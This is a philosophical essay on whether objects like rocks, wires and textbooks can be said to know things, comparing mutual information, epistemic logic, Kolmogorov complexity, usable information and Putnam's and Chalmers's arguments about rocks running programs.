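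A component knows a fact if its own state rules out every alternative to that fact. The object is in place 5 in every global state where the memory indicates place 5, so a memory that indicates place 5 knows where the object is. The unreliable casing could have the same imprint with the object in any of the eight places, so it knows nothing about where the object is, not even that it isn't in place 3.

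The two approaches that Rosenschein described disagree about the inscribed rock. If someone has carved a true sentence into the rock in a suitable formal language, the rock seems to meet the older condition as stated. On the rule of Fagin and colleagues, we have to ask whether the rock could have had the same carving if the sentence had been false. Engravers make mistakes, so it usually could. A timetable knows when the trains leave only if no possible state of the railway combines that timetable with different trains, which will surprise nobody who travels by rail. (A carved proof of a mathematical theorem is a strange case for this rule, since the theorem is true in every global state and even a blank rock therefore knows it.)

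Knowledge in this sense obeys a well-known system of logic called S5. Writing Kp for "the component knows that p", its characteristic axioms are these:

- If Kp and K(p implies q), then Kq.
- If Kp, then p.
- If Kp, then KKp.
- If not Kp, then K(not Kp).

S5 also includes the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not", and a rule that whatever is provable is known. The first axiom holds because, if p and "p implies q" are true in all the global states compatible with the component's local state, then q is true in all of them. The second axiom, factivity, holds because the actual global state is always one of those states.

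The last two axioms also follow from the definition, though they look much less plausible. They mean that a component that knows something knows that it does, and that a component that does not know something knows that it does not. The memory has the same local state in every global state in which it indicates place 5. The same global states are therefore compatible with its local state in each case, and it knows the same things. If it knows p in one of these global states, it knows p in all of them, and so it knows that it knows p. The same reasoning applies if it doesn't know p.

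Philosophers have objected to S5 as a logic of human knowledge because people fail to draw conclusions from what they know and are often unaware of their own ignorance. Fagin and colleagues answered that these objections don't affect their notion of knowledge, which is external. The designer of a system ascribes knowledge to its components, and a component need not be able to answer any questions based on what it knows. We can therefore say that a memory chip "knows that it doesn't know" something without implying that it reflects.

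This is why they were happy to ascribe knowledge to wires. They later wrote a textbook, *Reasoning About Knowledge*, with Yoram Moses. Its first chapter, *Introduction and Overview*, admits that it may seem strange to think of wires as agents who know facts, but defends it as useful. Suppose a wire in a lift carries a current only when the doors are closed. When the current is on, an engineer can say the wire knows the doors are closed, and can safely have the motor start on that signal. If the current could also come on with the doors open, the wire would not know they were closed, and the design would be dangerous.

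The notion can also show what a system can never do. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message over a line that may be down. If the message arrives, Bob knows that the line is up. Alice doesn't know whether it is up, but she knows that either it is up and Bob knows this, or it is down and Bob doesn't know that it is down. Now replace the state of the line with the weather in San Francisco, and suppose Alice and Bob observe what they can separately, never forget anything, and then communicate reliably and honestly. Alice can no longer be in the corresponding state of knowledge about rain. If it were dry, Bob could tell her that he didn't know it was raining, and she could deduce that it was dry. But neither of them knew that beforehand, and two people can't discover the weather just by talking to each other. The S5 axioms alone don't rule this state out, so Fagin and colleagues had to add another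 axiom for systems of this kind.

None of this settles whether wires really know anything. *Introduction and Overview* claims that the external notion captures one common use of the word "know", but it denies that there is a single right model of knowledge and recommends choosing one to suit the application. An engineer who says that a wire knows the doors are closed is doing much the same thing as McCarthy did when he ascribed beliefs to a thermostat. The motor will work equally well if we say only that the current guarantees that the doors are closed.

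The rules often give different results from the number of bits. The table adds two more casings, one that is right 90 per cent of the time and random otherwise, and one that reliably records only which half of the container the object is in.

| What records the object's place | Mutual information | What information it carries, for Dretske | What it knows, for Fagin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
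| Computer memory, always right | 3 bits | The exact place | The exact place |
| Casing, always right | 3 bits | The exact place | The exact place |
| Casing, right half the time and random otherwise | 0.78 bits | Nothing about the place | Nothing about the place |
| Casing, right 90 per cent of the time and random otherwise | 2.33 bits | Nothing about the place | Nothing about the place |
| Casing that records only the correct half | 1 bit | Which half | Which half |

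A gambler would prefer the casing that is right 90 per cent of the time to the one that records only the correct half. But under either of the stricter rules, only the second casing can give someone knowledge.

### Correlation is everywhere

Flint objected to the correlation account because nearly everything correlates with its surroundings, including the casing and the orbiting rock. Flint later added that the hair on your head must correspond to your surroundings in far more detail than any idea you could put into words.

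Mutual information is an even worse measure of self-knowledge. A computer that examined its own processor with an electron microscope and drew up a circuit diagram would be learning about itself. But the mutual information between any variable and itself is its entropy, since knowing X leaves no uncertainty about X. The computer therefore had perfect mutual information with itself before it began, as does every rock. Comparing the computer with the whole container doesn't help, because the container includes the computer, and knowing the state of the whole leaves no uncertainty about the part. One reader asked whether some part of the computer would be accumulating knowledge about the rest. It would, and measuring the mutual information between the diagram in memory and the processor does give a sensible answer, but someone has to decide which part to measure.

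One reply is to accept that rocks know things, as duck_master did. Another commenter on the series defended this view as a research strategy. The commenter proposed starting with "really basic" definitions, on which an object knows about something if there is mutual information between them, and constructing more complicated kinds of knowledge later. The commenter wanted to start this broadly because they thought an objective description of the world should be translatable into as many points of view as possible, and that a definition covering every physical object would not leave out anyone who matters. They called this "little baby panpsychism", but did not claim that rocks are conscious in any meaningful sense.

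The same commenter defined know-how just as simply, as an object's ability to take part successfully in some pattern. A screw "knows how" to fit into a threaded hole of the right size. An object learns if experience makes it better at satisfying some goal, and information is accessible to it if the information helps it satisfy that goal. If something happens while you are asleep and only rearranges a few of your cells, you have mutual information with the event but cannot use it.

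Flint liked the simplicity of this proposal but asked what a goal was supposed to be. The question is fair, because the proposal puts all the interesting differences between a rock and a person into the later stages. It is fine to use "know" for the first stage, but then saying that the rock knows about human affairs means only that it is correlated with them.

Another reply from duck_master is that what an object knows depends on how we describe it. If we describe the casing only by its colour, shape and weight, that description is the same wherever the object is, so it has no mutual information with the object's location. The memory keeps its 3 bits even if we ignore the individual electrons and look only at the stored digits. One commenter expected the casing's information to disappear as measurements became less precise, but the computer's to survive. Another pointed out that moving a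 rock on the moon by a couple of atoms would change the traces it acquires, whereas a ship moved by the same distance would draw the same map.

This real physical difference separates the computer and the ship from the rock, but it does not determine which level of description to use. If the right level is the one people can read with ordinary instruments, then whether the rock knows about human affairs depends on our equipment, and could change when somebody builds a better microscope. The definition of Fagin and colleagues leaves the same choice open, since a designer decides what to include in a component's local state. A designer can choose the description that suits the task, but Flint wanted to find knowledge in a system that nobody had designed to have any.

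A third reply is that Flint exaggerated how much information the casing has. Light reaches the casing from everywhere at once, and the effect of each photon depends on many things besides the object. One commenter compared this with a one-time pad, a method of encryption that combines a message with a random key. Suppose A is 0 or 1 depending on which half of the container the object is in, B is a random 0 or 1, and C is 0 if A and B match and 1 if they don't. Someone who sees only C learns nothing about A, because B is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but someone who also knows B can work out A. If the casing's imprints depend on background conditions that nobody knows, they might reveal very little about the object. Photographic film is different because we know and control the conditions in which light reaches it.

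Dretske's k, which stands for the receiver's background knowledge, supports the same point. A geologist who knew exactly what the rock's surface looked like last year could learn a lot from a new scratch. The rock has no background knowledge to combine with the scratch, so the scratch carries less information for it than for the geologist, if it makes sense to speak of information for a rock at all.

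Noise weakens Flint's counterexample but doesn't fully answer it. Unless the noise hides the object perfectly, some mutual information remains, and the casing has room for a very large number of imprints. Suppose that each is as unreliable as the one worth 0.78 bits, and that their errors are independent. If one imprint indicates place 5, the probability that the object is there is 9/16, or about 56 per cent. If two do, it is 81/88, or about 92 per cent, and if three do, it is 729/736, or about 99 per cent. The eye also relies on large numbers of imperfect receptors. If Dretske treats the tiny remaining chance of error as irrelevant, the casing may carry the information after all. If he counts it, it is hard to see how our eyes ever carry any. He needs some other way to distinguish the casing from the eye, and his appeal to belief provides one.

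### Digital abstraction layers

Flint tried to repair the correlation account by specifying the right level of description in physical terms. *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, a later post in the series, considers ways of sorting all of a system's exact physical configurations into groups. Such a grouping is a digital abstraction layer if knowing which group the system is in now is enough to predict which group it will be in next.

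The electrons in a computer's memory cell can be arranged in countless ways, but each arrangement counts as either "high" or "low", and knowing which cells are high and which are low is enough to predict what the computer will do next. Similarly, the atoms in DNA can be in many slightly different positions, but what matters is which of four molecules, known as A, C, G and T, comes next in the sequence. Two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it.

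Most ways of sorting configurations have no such predictive value. Flint's example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. One huge pattern in this game simulates the Game of Life itself, with each large cell made from thousands of small ones. We can predict the next large pattern from the present one if we sort configurations by which large cells are on, but not if we sort them by whether each row has an even or odd number of small cells on.

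The proposal defined knowledge as mutual information between the groups in a digital abstraction layer and the exact configuration of the whole system. This definition counts the computer's memory as knowledge and was meant to exclude the casing, whose scattered imprints do not form predictable groups. But it may not exclude every rock. Letters carved in granite will still be there tomorrow, so if we group the rock's configurations by how the carving looks, tomorrow's group is very predictable. The same is true of a microscopic scratch, as long as it lasts.

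Self-knowledge also remained a problem. A reader noticed that the exact configuration of a system determines which group it is in, so the mutual information between the two is the entropy of the group. Flint agreed and admitted overlooking this. Because the whole system includes the computer, the proposal as stated measures only how unpredictable the contents of the memory are. A memory full of random digits would score as well as one full of diagrams of its own processor. We could leave the computer out when we describe the rest of the system, but then the definition would not cover self-knowledge.

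Flint's own reason for giving up the proposal was the video recorder. It has a digital abstraction layer and stores everything the camera sees, so it has at least as much mutual information with its surroundings as a computer that uses the same images to build a model. Flint was willing to grant the recorder some knowledge. The difficulty arises when a computer turns its recordings into a model and then deletes them. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that no calculation from a set of data can increase its mutual information with the world. For example, if a memory with 3 bits about an object's location keeps only the fact that the object is in the left half, it has 1 bit. The robot vacuum that replaces its videos with a theory of human psychology almost certainly loses information, so on this definition it knows less than before.

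A defender of the correlation account could insist that this is correct. The vacuum did lose information about who walked past the sofa on Tuesday, and the owner is worried about what the vacuum can now do, which may differ from how much it knows. But the defender would then have to say that a scientist who works out a law from a notebook of measurements, and adds only the law to the notebook, has learned nothing by doing so.

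### Why a thermometer has no beliefs

Dretske's theory of belief handles the recorder better, because it makes discarding information part of having a belief. He compared sensory experience to a photograph, which contains a lot of information at once. If you glance around a well-lit room with 28 people in it, you may see all of them, and your experience then contains the information that there are 28. But you don't believe there are 28, because you haven't counted. To believe it, you would have to extract that one piece of information and leave out what the people were wearing and where they stood, a step Dretske called digitalization.

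A program that recognises the letter A must likewise ignore the letter's size, colour and angle and produce the same result for every A. Dretske argued that if it passed on everything it received, we could not credit it with recognising anything. The video recorder passes on everything it receives, so it has no beliefs and, on his account, no knowledge, however many bits it stores.

Dretske accepted that thermometers, voltmeters and radios carry information, as we do. But a thermometer reading of 20 degrees also carries the information that the temperature is above 15 degrees, that it is not 30, and everything else that follows by law from its being 20. Nothing in the thermometer makes any one of these facts the one it believes. Dretske thought that in our case learning determines which fact we believe. A child who learns to recognise water is only ever praised for pointing at things that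 contain oxygen atoms, because all water contains them. We can check that the child has not learned the concept of oxygen by presenting some rust, which also contains oxygen but which the child will not call water. Once learning has given an internal state the function of indicating water, that state can also occur by mistake, as a false belief, whereas a signal can't carry false information.

This explains why the orbiting rock, the casing and the thermometer know nothing, even when they carry information as reliably as our eyes do. It is less clear whether this excludes every simple device. A thermostat that registers only "too cold" or "warm enough" discards nearly everything about the room, much as the letter-reading program discards the colour of the ink. The thermostat did not learn to do this, but Dretske allowed that we might be born with some of our concepts. If a frog can inherit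 the state that picks out flies, Dretske must explain why a thermostat can't get the state that picks out cold rooms from its manufacturer.

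## Information that is present but cannot be extracted

The object in Flint's container could have been somewhere else, and the lift doors could have been open. Mathematical facts are different, because nothing that happens in the world could make 7 even. If knowledge is a kind of correlation, it is hard to see how anyone could know a mathematical fact.

### Who knows a theorem?

The question of whether a theorem is true has only one possible answer, so its entropy is 0 bits and nothing can have mutual information with it. If knowledge is mutual information, no mathematician has ever known a theorem. Dretske's rule has the same consequence, because it requires a fact's probability to be below 1 beforehand, and a theorem's probability is always 1.

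The first account implies that Euclid did not know that there are infinitely many primes. The definition of Fagin and colleagues has the opposite fault, since it implies that everything, even a rock, knows every theorem.

Neither account captures what mathematicians learned when the Riemann hypothesis was proved. In a 2021 comment on Flint's post, duck_master gave the hypothesis admittedly made-up odds of 70 per cent true, 20 per cent false and 10 per cent undecidable, and did not count this as knowing the answer. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof produced with Claude, the company's AI model. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.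 But mathematicians' mutual information with the hypothesis was 0 bits both before and after the proof, and on the definition of Fagin and colleagues, they and every rock had known the answer all along.

On duck_master's guess, a rock with this proof carved on it would know the answer. The proof has 17 million lines, which would make a column 170 kilometres long if they were carved a centimetre apart. Someone who read them all might still not understand why the hypothesis is true. In the Associated Press story *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, trusted the computer's check but said that he did not yet understand the proof. He had good grounds for believing that the hypothesis is true, but he did not yet know the reason, which was somewhere in those lines.

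The answer to a mathematical question can't vary, so a defender of mutual information could vary the question instead. duck_master had no idea what 384384 × 20201 was until a calculator gave 7,764,941,184. If we pick many such pairs of numbers at random, the right answers will vary. A calculator's answers will have high mutual information with the right ones, while a guesser's will have almost none. This seems a reasonable way to measure skill at multiplication, but it does not help with the Riemann hypothesis, which is a single question that anyone can answer "true" without knowing whether it is true.

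The other account has a fault that logicians call logical omniscience. Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, define it as agents knowing all tautologies and all the logical consequences of what they know. It affects all the usual models of knowledge, in which possible worlds take the place of global states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear a hen clucking in the yard but could not hear the dog, because it never barks. Every world that fits what she hears contains a hen, but only some contain a dog, so she knows there is a hen but not whether there is a dog. The model handles this example well, but it also implies that anyone who knows the rules of chess knows whether White can force a win. Halpern and Pucella point out that security researchers need to reason about attackers who cannot factor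 a large number, and no such attacker can be logically omniscient.

They compare several remedies. We can list the sentences that an agent knows. We can require that the agent be aware of a sentence as well as have information that guarantees it. We can let agents consider impossible worlds in which a theorem is false. Or we can give the agent an algorithm that returns "Yes", "No" or "?" for each sentence, and say that the agent knows exactly the sentences that get a "Yes".

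An ordinary rock computes nothing, so the natural choice of algorithm for it is one that always returns "?", and the rock then knows nothing. But the logic doesn't require this choice. Halpern and Pucella show that for any finite list of sentences, there is a model of this kind in which the agent knows only those sentences. We can therefore model a rock that knows only the Riemann hypothesis. To rule it out, we need an independent way of saying what a rock, or somebody with a rock, can work out.

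### Two primes on a stone

Suppose a mason picks two large prime numbers at random, multiplies them and carves only the product into a stone. A whole number can be broken into primes in only one way, so the product determines both factors and, in Shannon's terms, leaves no uncertainty about them. A computer can multiply the primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but recovering them from the product may be impossible in practice because it can take longer than anyone has. The widely used encryption method RSA depends on this difficulty.

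The primes must be large enough that factoring their product is impractical, and the record for factoring rose in September 2026. The engineer Eric Lu factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number from an old public challenge. He used no new algorithm, and the work took about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time at an estimated cost of $414,000, according to the Root.cz article *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). On 19 September, Stephen Weis factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 with Claude and published both primes in *RSA-896* (2026).

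A careful mason should therefore use a 2,048-bit product, which has 617 digits. The rumours in late November that AI had broken RSA were false, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. The anonymous tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that a 2,048-bit number is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. If RSA-896 took no more work than RSA-260, a million graphics processors would need about 470,000 years to factor the 2,048-bit number. That figure is extrapolated from current methods, and nobody has proved that no fast method exists. In November Google published a proof by its AI system Cogentic that would improve the best guarantee on factoring time, which dates from 1992. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) notes that the result still needs checking and does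 not break RSA in practice.

If someone had carved RSA-896 into a stone in 2021, the carved number would have determined both of its prime factors from the start. If a stone knows whatever people can feasibly extract from it, this stone would have learned two 135-digit primes on 19 September 2026, though nothing happened to it that day. It is much more natural to say that Weis learned them.

### Short programs that take forever

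Chloe Thompson wanted to measure how usable the information in an object is. In the comments on Flint's post, Thompson described two ways it can be hard to use. A map might be locked in a safe, or we might have no map, only the sensor readings from a go-kart that has driven around the area. Thompson set the safe aside because a map at the bottom of the ocean still seems to contain knowledge. The go-kart's readings are harder to use than a map because it takes more of an algorithm to work out from them which road to take.

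This led Thompson to the measure K(x) − K(x|r), which is based on Kolmogorov complexity. It is how much shorter the shortest program that outputs x becomes when the program is given r as input.

We can try this on the mason's stone. Let x be the two primes and r their product.

- **Without the stone**, there is generally no way to specify two random 1,024-bit primes that is much shorter than writing them out, so K(x) is a little over 2,000 bits.
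- **With the stone**, a program can try dividing the product by 2, 3, 4 and so on until a number goes in exactly, and then output that number and the result of the division. This takes a few lines of code, so K(x|r) is small.

The difference is most of the 2,000 bits, and it would hardly change if the mason had carved the primes themselves. But the short program would have to try something like 10³⁰⁸ divisions, which Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count because it measures only a program's length.

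Thompson soon noticed this and concluded that the proposal rested on a confusion between the length of a program and the time and memory it needs. Thompson had also suggested averaging the measure over many cases to exclude chance matches, but the average turned out to be close to ordinary mutual information, which Flint had already rejected. Chris_Leong suggested weighing the value of what a decoder gets out of an object against the decoder's complexity. This has the same problem with the stone, because trial division is a very simple decoder.

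A short program can also find the shortest proof of any provable statement by checking every possible proof in order of length. So by Thompson's measure, a stone engraved with only a provable statement contains almost all the information in that statement's shortest proof. duck_master's guess that the rock needs the proof carved on it makes sense only if we also count the work of finding the proof.

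### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the reader's limits into the measure. Suppose a reader wants to predict Y and may look at X. Usable information is calculated as follows:

1. Choose a set V of prediction rules that the reader is able to use. Each rule turns what the reader sees into probabilities for the possible answers, and the reader may always ignore X.
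2. Score each prediction by −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer, so that lower scores are better. Let H_V(Y) be the best average score that any rule in V achieves without X.
3. Let H_V(Y|X) be the best average score with X.
4. The usable information that X provides about Y is I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible rule, this is just mutual information.

Suppose the mason carves many stones, each with a different product, and we want to predict whether the smaller prime on each stone leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. The two remainders are about equally common, so the best score without the stone is 1 bit. A reader with unlimited computing power can factor the product and score 0, so the stone provides that reader with 1 bit of usable information. As far as anyone knows, a reader with a year and an ordinary computer can do no better than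 even odds, so the stone provides that reader with 0 bits. If someone found a quick method that was right three times in four, and used it to make predictions with 75% confidence, the best score would be about 0.81 bits and the stone would provide about 0.19 bits.

These figures are averages over many stones. Later researchers developed a version for single cases, described in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), that can give negative values. With the quick method, a stone gives the reader about 0.58 bits when the method is right and −1 bit when it is wrong, because the reader would then have done better to ignore the stone. This removes one complaint about mutual information, which assigned the unreliable casing 0.78 bits even on a day when its imprint was misleading.

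Measuring knowledge by usable information also avoids the conclusion that the object's location knows what is in the computer's memory. Mutual information is the same in both directions, but usable information can differ. For example, it is easy to calculate the product of two large primes but impractical to find the primes from their product.

The most important change is that calculation can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues use the example of encrypted messages. A reader with unlimited computing power could learn the same things from the encrypted text as from the plain text, but a human reader can predict far more from the plain text. Decryption therefore greatly increases usable information without adding any mutual information. The scientist who replaces a notebook of measurements with a law and the robot vacuum that replaces its videos with a theory of human psychology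 may also have increased their usable information, even though both knew less afterwards on the correlation account.

How much a reader can extract also depends on what the reader already knows. duck_master mentioned a computer that stores only cryptographic hashes of what it observes. A hash is a scrambled summary that is easy to calculate from the original but very hard to reverse, so duck_master thought nobody could act on the computer's records. That is right for a long video, but if the computer stores a hash of which of eight places an object is in, anyone who knows the method can hash all eight possibilities, see which one matches, and recover the full 3 bits.

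Usable information does not solve the problem about theorems, though. If Y is whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, a reader who is allowed to use the rule "always say it is true" gets a perfect score without looking at anything, so every proof of the hypothesis provides 0 bits, however clear it is.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what a mathematician gains. It begins with puzzles of this kind. Mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without new data, and the program AlphaZero became superhuman at games by playing against itself, given only the rules. Yet standard information theory implies that hardly any information was gained in either case.

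Their measure, epiplexity, is based on describing data in two parts. The first part is a model that runs within a time limit, and the second is whatever one must add to recover the exact data from it. In the shortest such description, the length of the model is the data's epiplexity, and the remainder counts as randomness. Photographs of animals have a lot of structure for a model to capture. Shuffling their pixels makes them more random but removes nearly all of that structure.

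This bears on a question Flint asked Chris_Leong in 2021. Flint suggested that a random string and a string describing the fundamental laws of physics would both have high Kolmogorov complexity, and asked why only the second gives its reader power over the world. Part of the answer is that the random string contains no structure to learn. But epiplexity does not depend on how useful the structure is, as Finzi and colleagues stress, so a detailed grammar of a dead language might score as highly as a physics textbook.

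### Secrets and waterfalls

Cryptographers design procedures in which one machine proves to another that it has a secret without revealing it, so they needed to define when a machine knows a secret. *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (1992), by Mihir Bellare and Oded Goldreich, defines this in terms of a knowledge extractor, an efficient procedure that could recover the secret by running the machine.

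A small example shows how this works. The secret is a number whose square leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The machine has the number 10, which qualifies, because 100 is 77 plus 23. (With a large enough product of two primes in place of 77, finding such a number is as hard as factoring the product.)

1. The machine picks a random number, say 3, and announces the remainder of its square, which is 9.
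2. The other party tosses a coin. On heads, the machine must reveal the random number, 3. On tails, it must reveal the random number times the secret, 30.
3. The other party checks the answer. On heads, 3 squared should leave 9. On tails, 30 squared should leave the same remainder as 9 × 23, and both leave 53.

Neither answer reveals the secret by itself. A machine without the secret can prepare for heads or tails but not both, so it fails half the time. Its chance of passing 20 rounds in a row is less than one in a million.

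Unlike the other party, the extractor can rewind the machine. It runs the machine until it has announced 9, asks for the random number and gets 3. Then it rewinds the machine to the moment after the announcement, asks the other question and gets 30. Dividing 30 by 3 gives 10. Bellare and Goldreich required that an extractor succeed with any machine that passes more often than a cheat would by luck, though the extractor may take longer if the machine passes only slightly more often.

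This definition is attractive for Flint's purposes because it concerns what somebody could get out of a machine and does not mention belief. But it applies only to machines that pass the test. A rock with the secret carved on it never passes, because it answers no questions. Neither does a machine that has the secret but withholds it, which was the case that worried Flint. The definition is also trivial when the secret is easy to find. An extractor can solve the puzzle about 77 without running the machine, so it would produce the answer whatever object it was given.

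So we should ask what the machine contributes. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, made a similar point in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He was replying to an argument, associated with Hilary Putnam and John Searle, that almost any complicated physical process carries out almost any computation under some interpretation. By this argument, a waterfall plays excellent chess, because it passes through so many states that we can pair them with the right chess positions and moves.

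Aaronson replied that we must work out which chess moves are good before we can pair them with states of the waterfall. He proposed comparing a chess program that can consult the waterfall with one that can't. If the program without the waterfall can play just as well, using about as much time and memory, then the waterfall contributes nothing. A chess computer would contribute a great deal, since a program that consulted it could skip nearly all the computation.

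The mason's stone fails in the same way as the waterfall. Anyone who wants to factor a number already has the number, so a stone with that number carved on it doesn't help. If the mason had also carved one of the primes, the reader could find the other with a single division instead of an impossible search.

Decoding the orbiting rock would take an enormous amount of work, but the reader would learn facts about human affairs that no one could calculate without the rock or some other evidence. Aaronson's argument is therefore much stronger against the claim that a rock knows mathematics than against the claim that it knows history.

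### The alien textbook and the data recorder

Flint also posed the harder problem of explaining what a textbook has that a data recorder lacks. In his example, the textbook is an alien artifact that lands on Earth, inscribed with a theory of spaceship design. It starts by using pictures to introduce simple concepts, then builds up to the full theory, so that any intelligent species could follow it. The data recorder has crossed the cosmos storing sensor readings, from which a sufficiently intelligent mind could derive the same theory. Neither object predicts or does anything by itself, and the recorder almost certainly matches the universe in more detail, since it has data on particular stars and planets that the textbook omits.

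The natural answer is that the theory is much easier to extract from the textbook. Suppose we want to know which of several engine designs would work. A team of engineers with a year to work on it would get a lot of usable information from the textbook and very little from the recorder, while a reader with unlimited computing power could get the answer from either.

One might object that this is a fact about the engineers. Flint gave two replies to the view that knowledge is relative to a recipient. The first was that people could probably decode the recorder too, given enough time. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks there is a sharp line between what we can and can't decode, but decoding the recorder would still take more effort than reading the textbook. The second was that there must be an objective difference between a painstakingly accurate history of a battle and a careless collection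 of stories about it. There surely is, but those books differ in accuracy and not in how easy they are to read, while the textbook and the recorder may be equally accurate.

A better reply is that something can depend on the reader and still be objective. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not, in ordinary amounts, to people. Its toxicity depends on who eats it, but not on anyone's opinion. Likewise, how much a reader could get from the textbook or the recorder is a matter of fact once we specify the reader and a time limit. This gives Flint the objective difference he asked Chris_Leong about.

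It doesn't give a ranking that holds for every reader. A species that could not see pictures but could sense radiation directly might find the recorder easier than the textbook. Kolmogorov complexity has a similar problem, because the shortest program for something depends on the programming language. But as Finzi and colleagues explain, switching between two general-purpose languages changes that length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the program is for, since one can always add a translator. Perhaps the species could likewise build a device that turned pictures into something it could sense. If that took far less work than deriving spaceship design from raw data, the textbook would still be easier.

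But a translator may contain any amount of information itself. A reader who already knew how to build spaceships could "translate" any pebble into a manual for building them. Flint raised a similar case, asking whether an ordinary rock contains as much knowledge as a chemistry textbook if a superintelligence could derive chemistry from it. We should ask how much of the chemistry came from the rock. Xu and colleagues measure this by subtracting what the reader could have predicted without looking. By this measure, a superintelligence that already knew chemistry would get nothing from either the rock or the textbook.

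The difficulty of extracting information therefore separates the alien textbook from the recorder fairly well, but it doesn't follow that the textbook knows how to build a spaceship. Timetables are also easy to read. Flint thought it absurd to say that a chemistry textbook contains no knowledge, and most people would agree. But they would also say that a library contains a great deal of knowledge without supposing that the building knows any chemistry. In each case, the ease of extraction matters to a reader, who is the one who ends up knowing something.

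We could instead treat the object as its own reader by letting V contain only the prediction rules that the object itself can carry out. A robot vacuum has a processor and limited running time, so the amount of information it could extract from its own videos is well defined, and may be far less than its owner could extract. An ordinary rock can't carry out any prediction rule, so it extracts nothing from what is carved on it, and the alien textbook likewise extracts nothing from its own text.

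## Knowledge as representation

If an object must extract information to know anything, then no book knows anything. Under duck_master's second, less demanding definition, a thing knows a fact if and only if it contains a sufficiently simple representation of that fact. The alien textbook would then know how to build a spaceship, even if nobody ever read it.

This definition depends on what counts as a representation. duck_master used the word loosely, holding that the orbiting rock represents human affairs in the form of Fisher information, a statistical measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. If that counts, the definition adds little to the correlation account. Representations in the ordinary sense can also be wrong, as when a map shows a lake where there is none. But a rock that is wet because someone emptied a bucket over it does not misrepresent the weather.

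Suppose that three rocks bear the same jagged line, which matches the skyline of a nearby island:

- **The carved rock** is the work of a fisherman, who looked across the water and copied what he saw.
- **The cracked rock** split in the frost, and the crack happens to match the skyline.
- **The bleached rock** lies in a cave. A small hole in the cave wall projects an image of the island onto it, and over the centuries the light has bleached the skyline into its surface.

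### Likeness

Flint considered the idea that a mark represents whatever it resembles, and described a way to measure resemblance. One converts a street map and an aerial photograph of the same town to shades of grey and compares them point by point. If the map is any good, the shade of a point on it helps one guess the shade of the same point in the photograph. One could similarly compare the positions of figurines on a military planning table with the positions of real cities.

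When a map is a computer file, we cannot find its relationship to the coastline by comparing the two. The file must be related to the coastline somehow, because software can draw the coast from it, but the zeros and ones in the computer's memory do not form the shape of a coast. A representation therefore need not resemble what it represents.

Resemblance is not enough for representation either. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant accidentally drawing a picture of Winston Churchill as it crawls across sand. *The Brain in a Vat Argument*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that few people would say the ant had represented Churchill. Putnam held that a term refers to an object only if there is an appropriate causal connection between them. The ant's line has no such connection to Churchill, and neither does the crack in the rock to the island.

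The carving and the island also resemble each other equally, but the island does not represent the carving. In most respects, a carved rock looks much more like other rocks than like an island.

### Can a rock run any program?

The computer file matches the coast once we translate its zeros and ones into points on a page, so one could defend resemblance by allowing for translation. But if we may choose any translation, we can make any rock match any coast.

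Putnam gave a precise argument of this kind in 1988, about computation. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets it out and replies to it. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for which state follows which. Putnam's example simply alternates between two states, A and B. He argued that any ordinary object, such as a rock, runs this machine between 12:00 and 12:07:

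1. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly.
2. Call the physical states that it passes through in the first minute s1, those in the second minute s2, and so on up to s7.
3. Let A mean "s1, s3, s5 or s7", and let B mean "s2, s4 or s6".
4. The rock then goes through the sequence A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the machine should.

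The same method works for any finite automaton that takes no input. If running the right automaton is all it takes to have a mind, rocks seem to have minds. And if a computer represents a coast only because of the program it runs, rocks represent coasts too.

Chalmers replied that Putnam had matched the rock to only one run of the automaton, whereas running a program also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a physical state that is in neither group. The automaton may also have rules for states it never reaches in that run, such as a rule that D follows C, and nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

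Chalmers went on to show that this reply does not solve the problem. Suppose that the rock contains a clock, meaning a part that reliably passes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, meaning a part that stays in whatever state someone puts it in. A mark on the rock could serve as the dial. We can let the clock's states stand for one run of the automaton when the dial is at its first setting, for a run from a different starting state at its second setting, and so on until we have covered every state. The rock then satisfies all the conditions about what would have happened, so it does run every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concluded that these automata are too trivial to describe a mind, since each one only follows a fixed sequence of states from wherever it starts.

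Automata with inputs are harder to imitate, because what they do next depends on what they receive. But a system can still imitate one without doing the same computation, by recording each input separately. For example, a program might work out whether a number is prime and then output zero whatever the answer. A device that always outputs zero would count as running this program if it had a dial and kept a record of its inputs.

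Chalmers therefore turned to automata whose states have several components. To run one, a system needs a separate part for each component, and each part must change in the right way for every combination of states the parts could be in. Computers and brains work this way. A system could imitate this by record-keeping only if every part stored the history of all the others. With only three parts, it would triple in size at each step, which no rock does, and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps.

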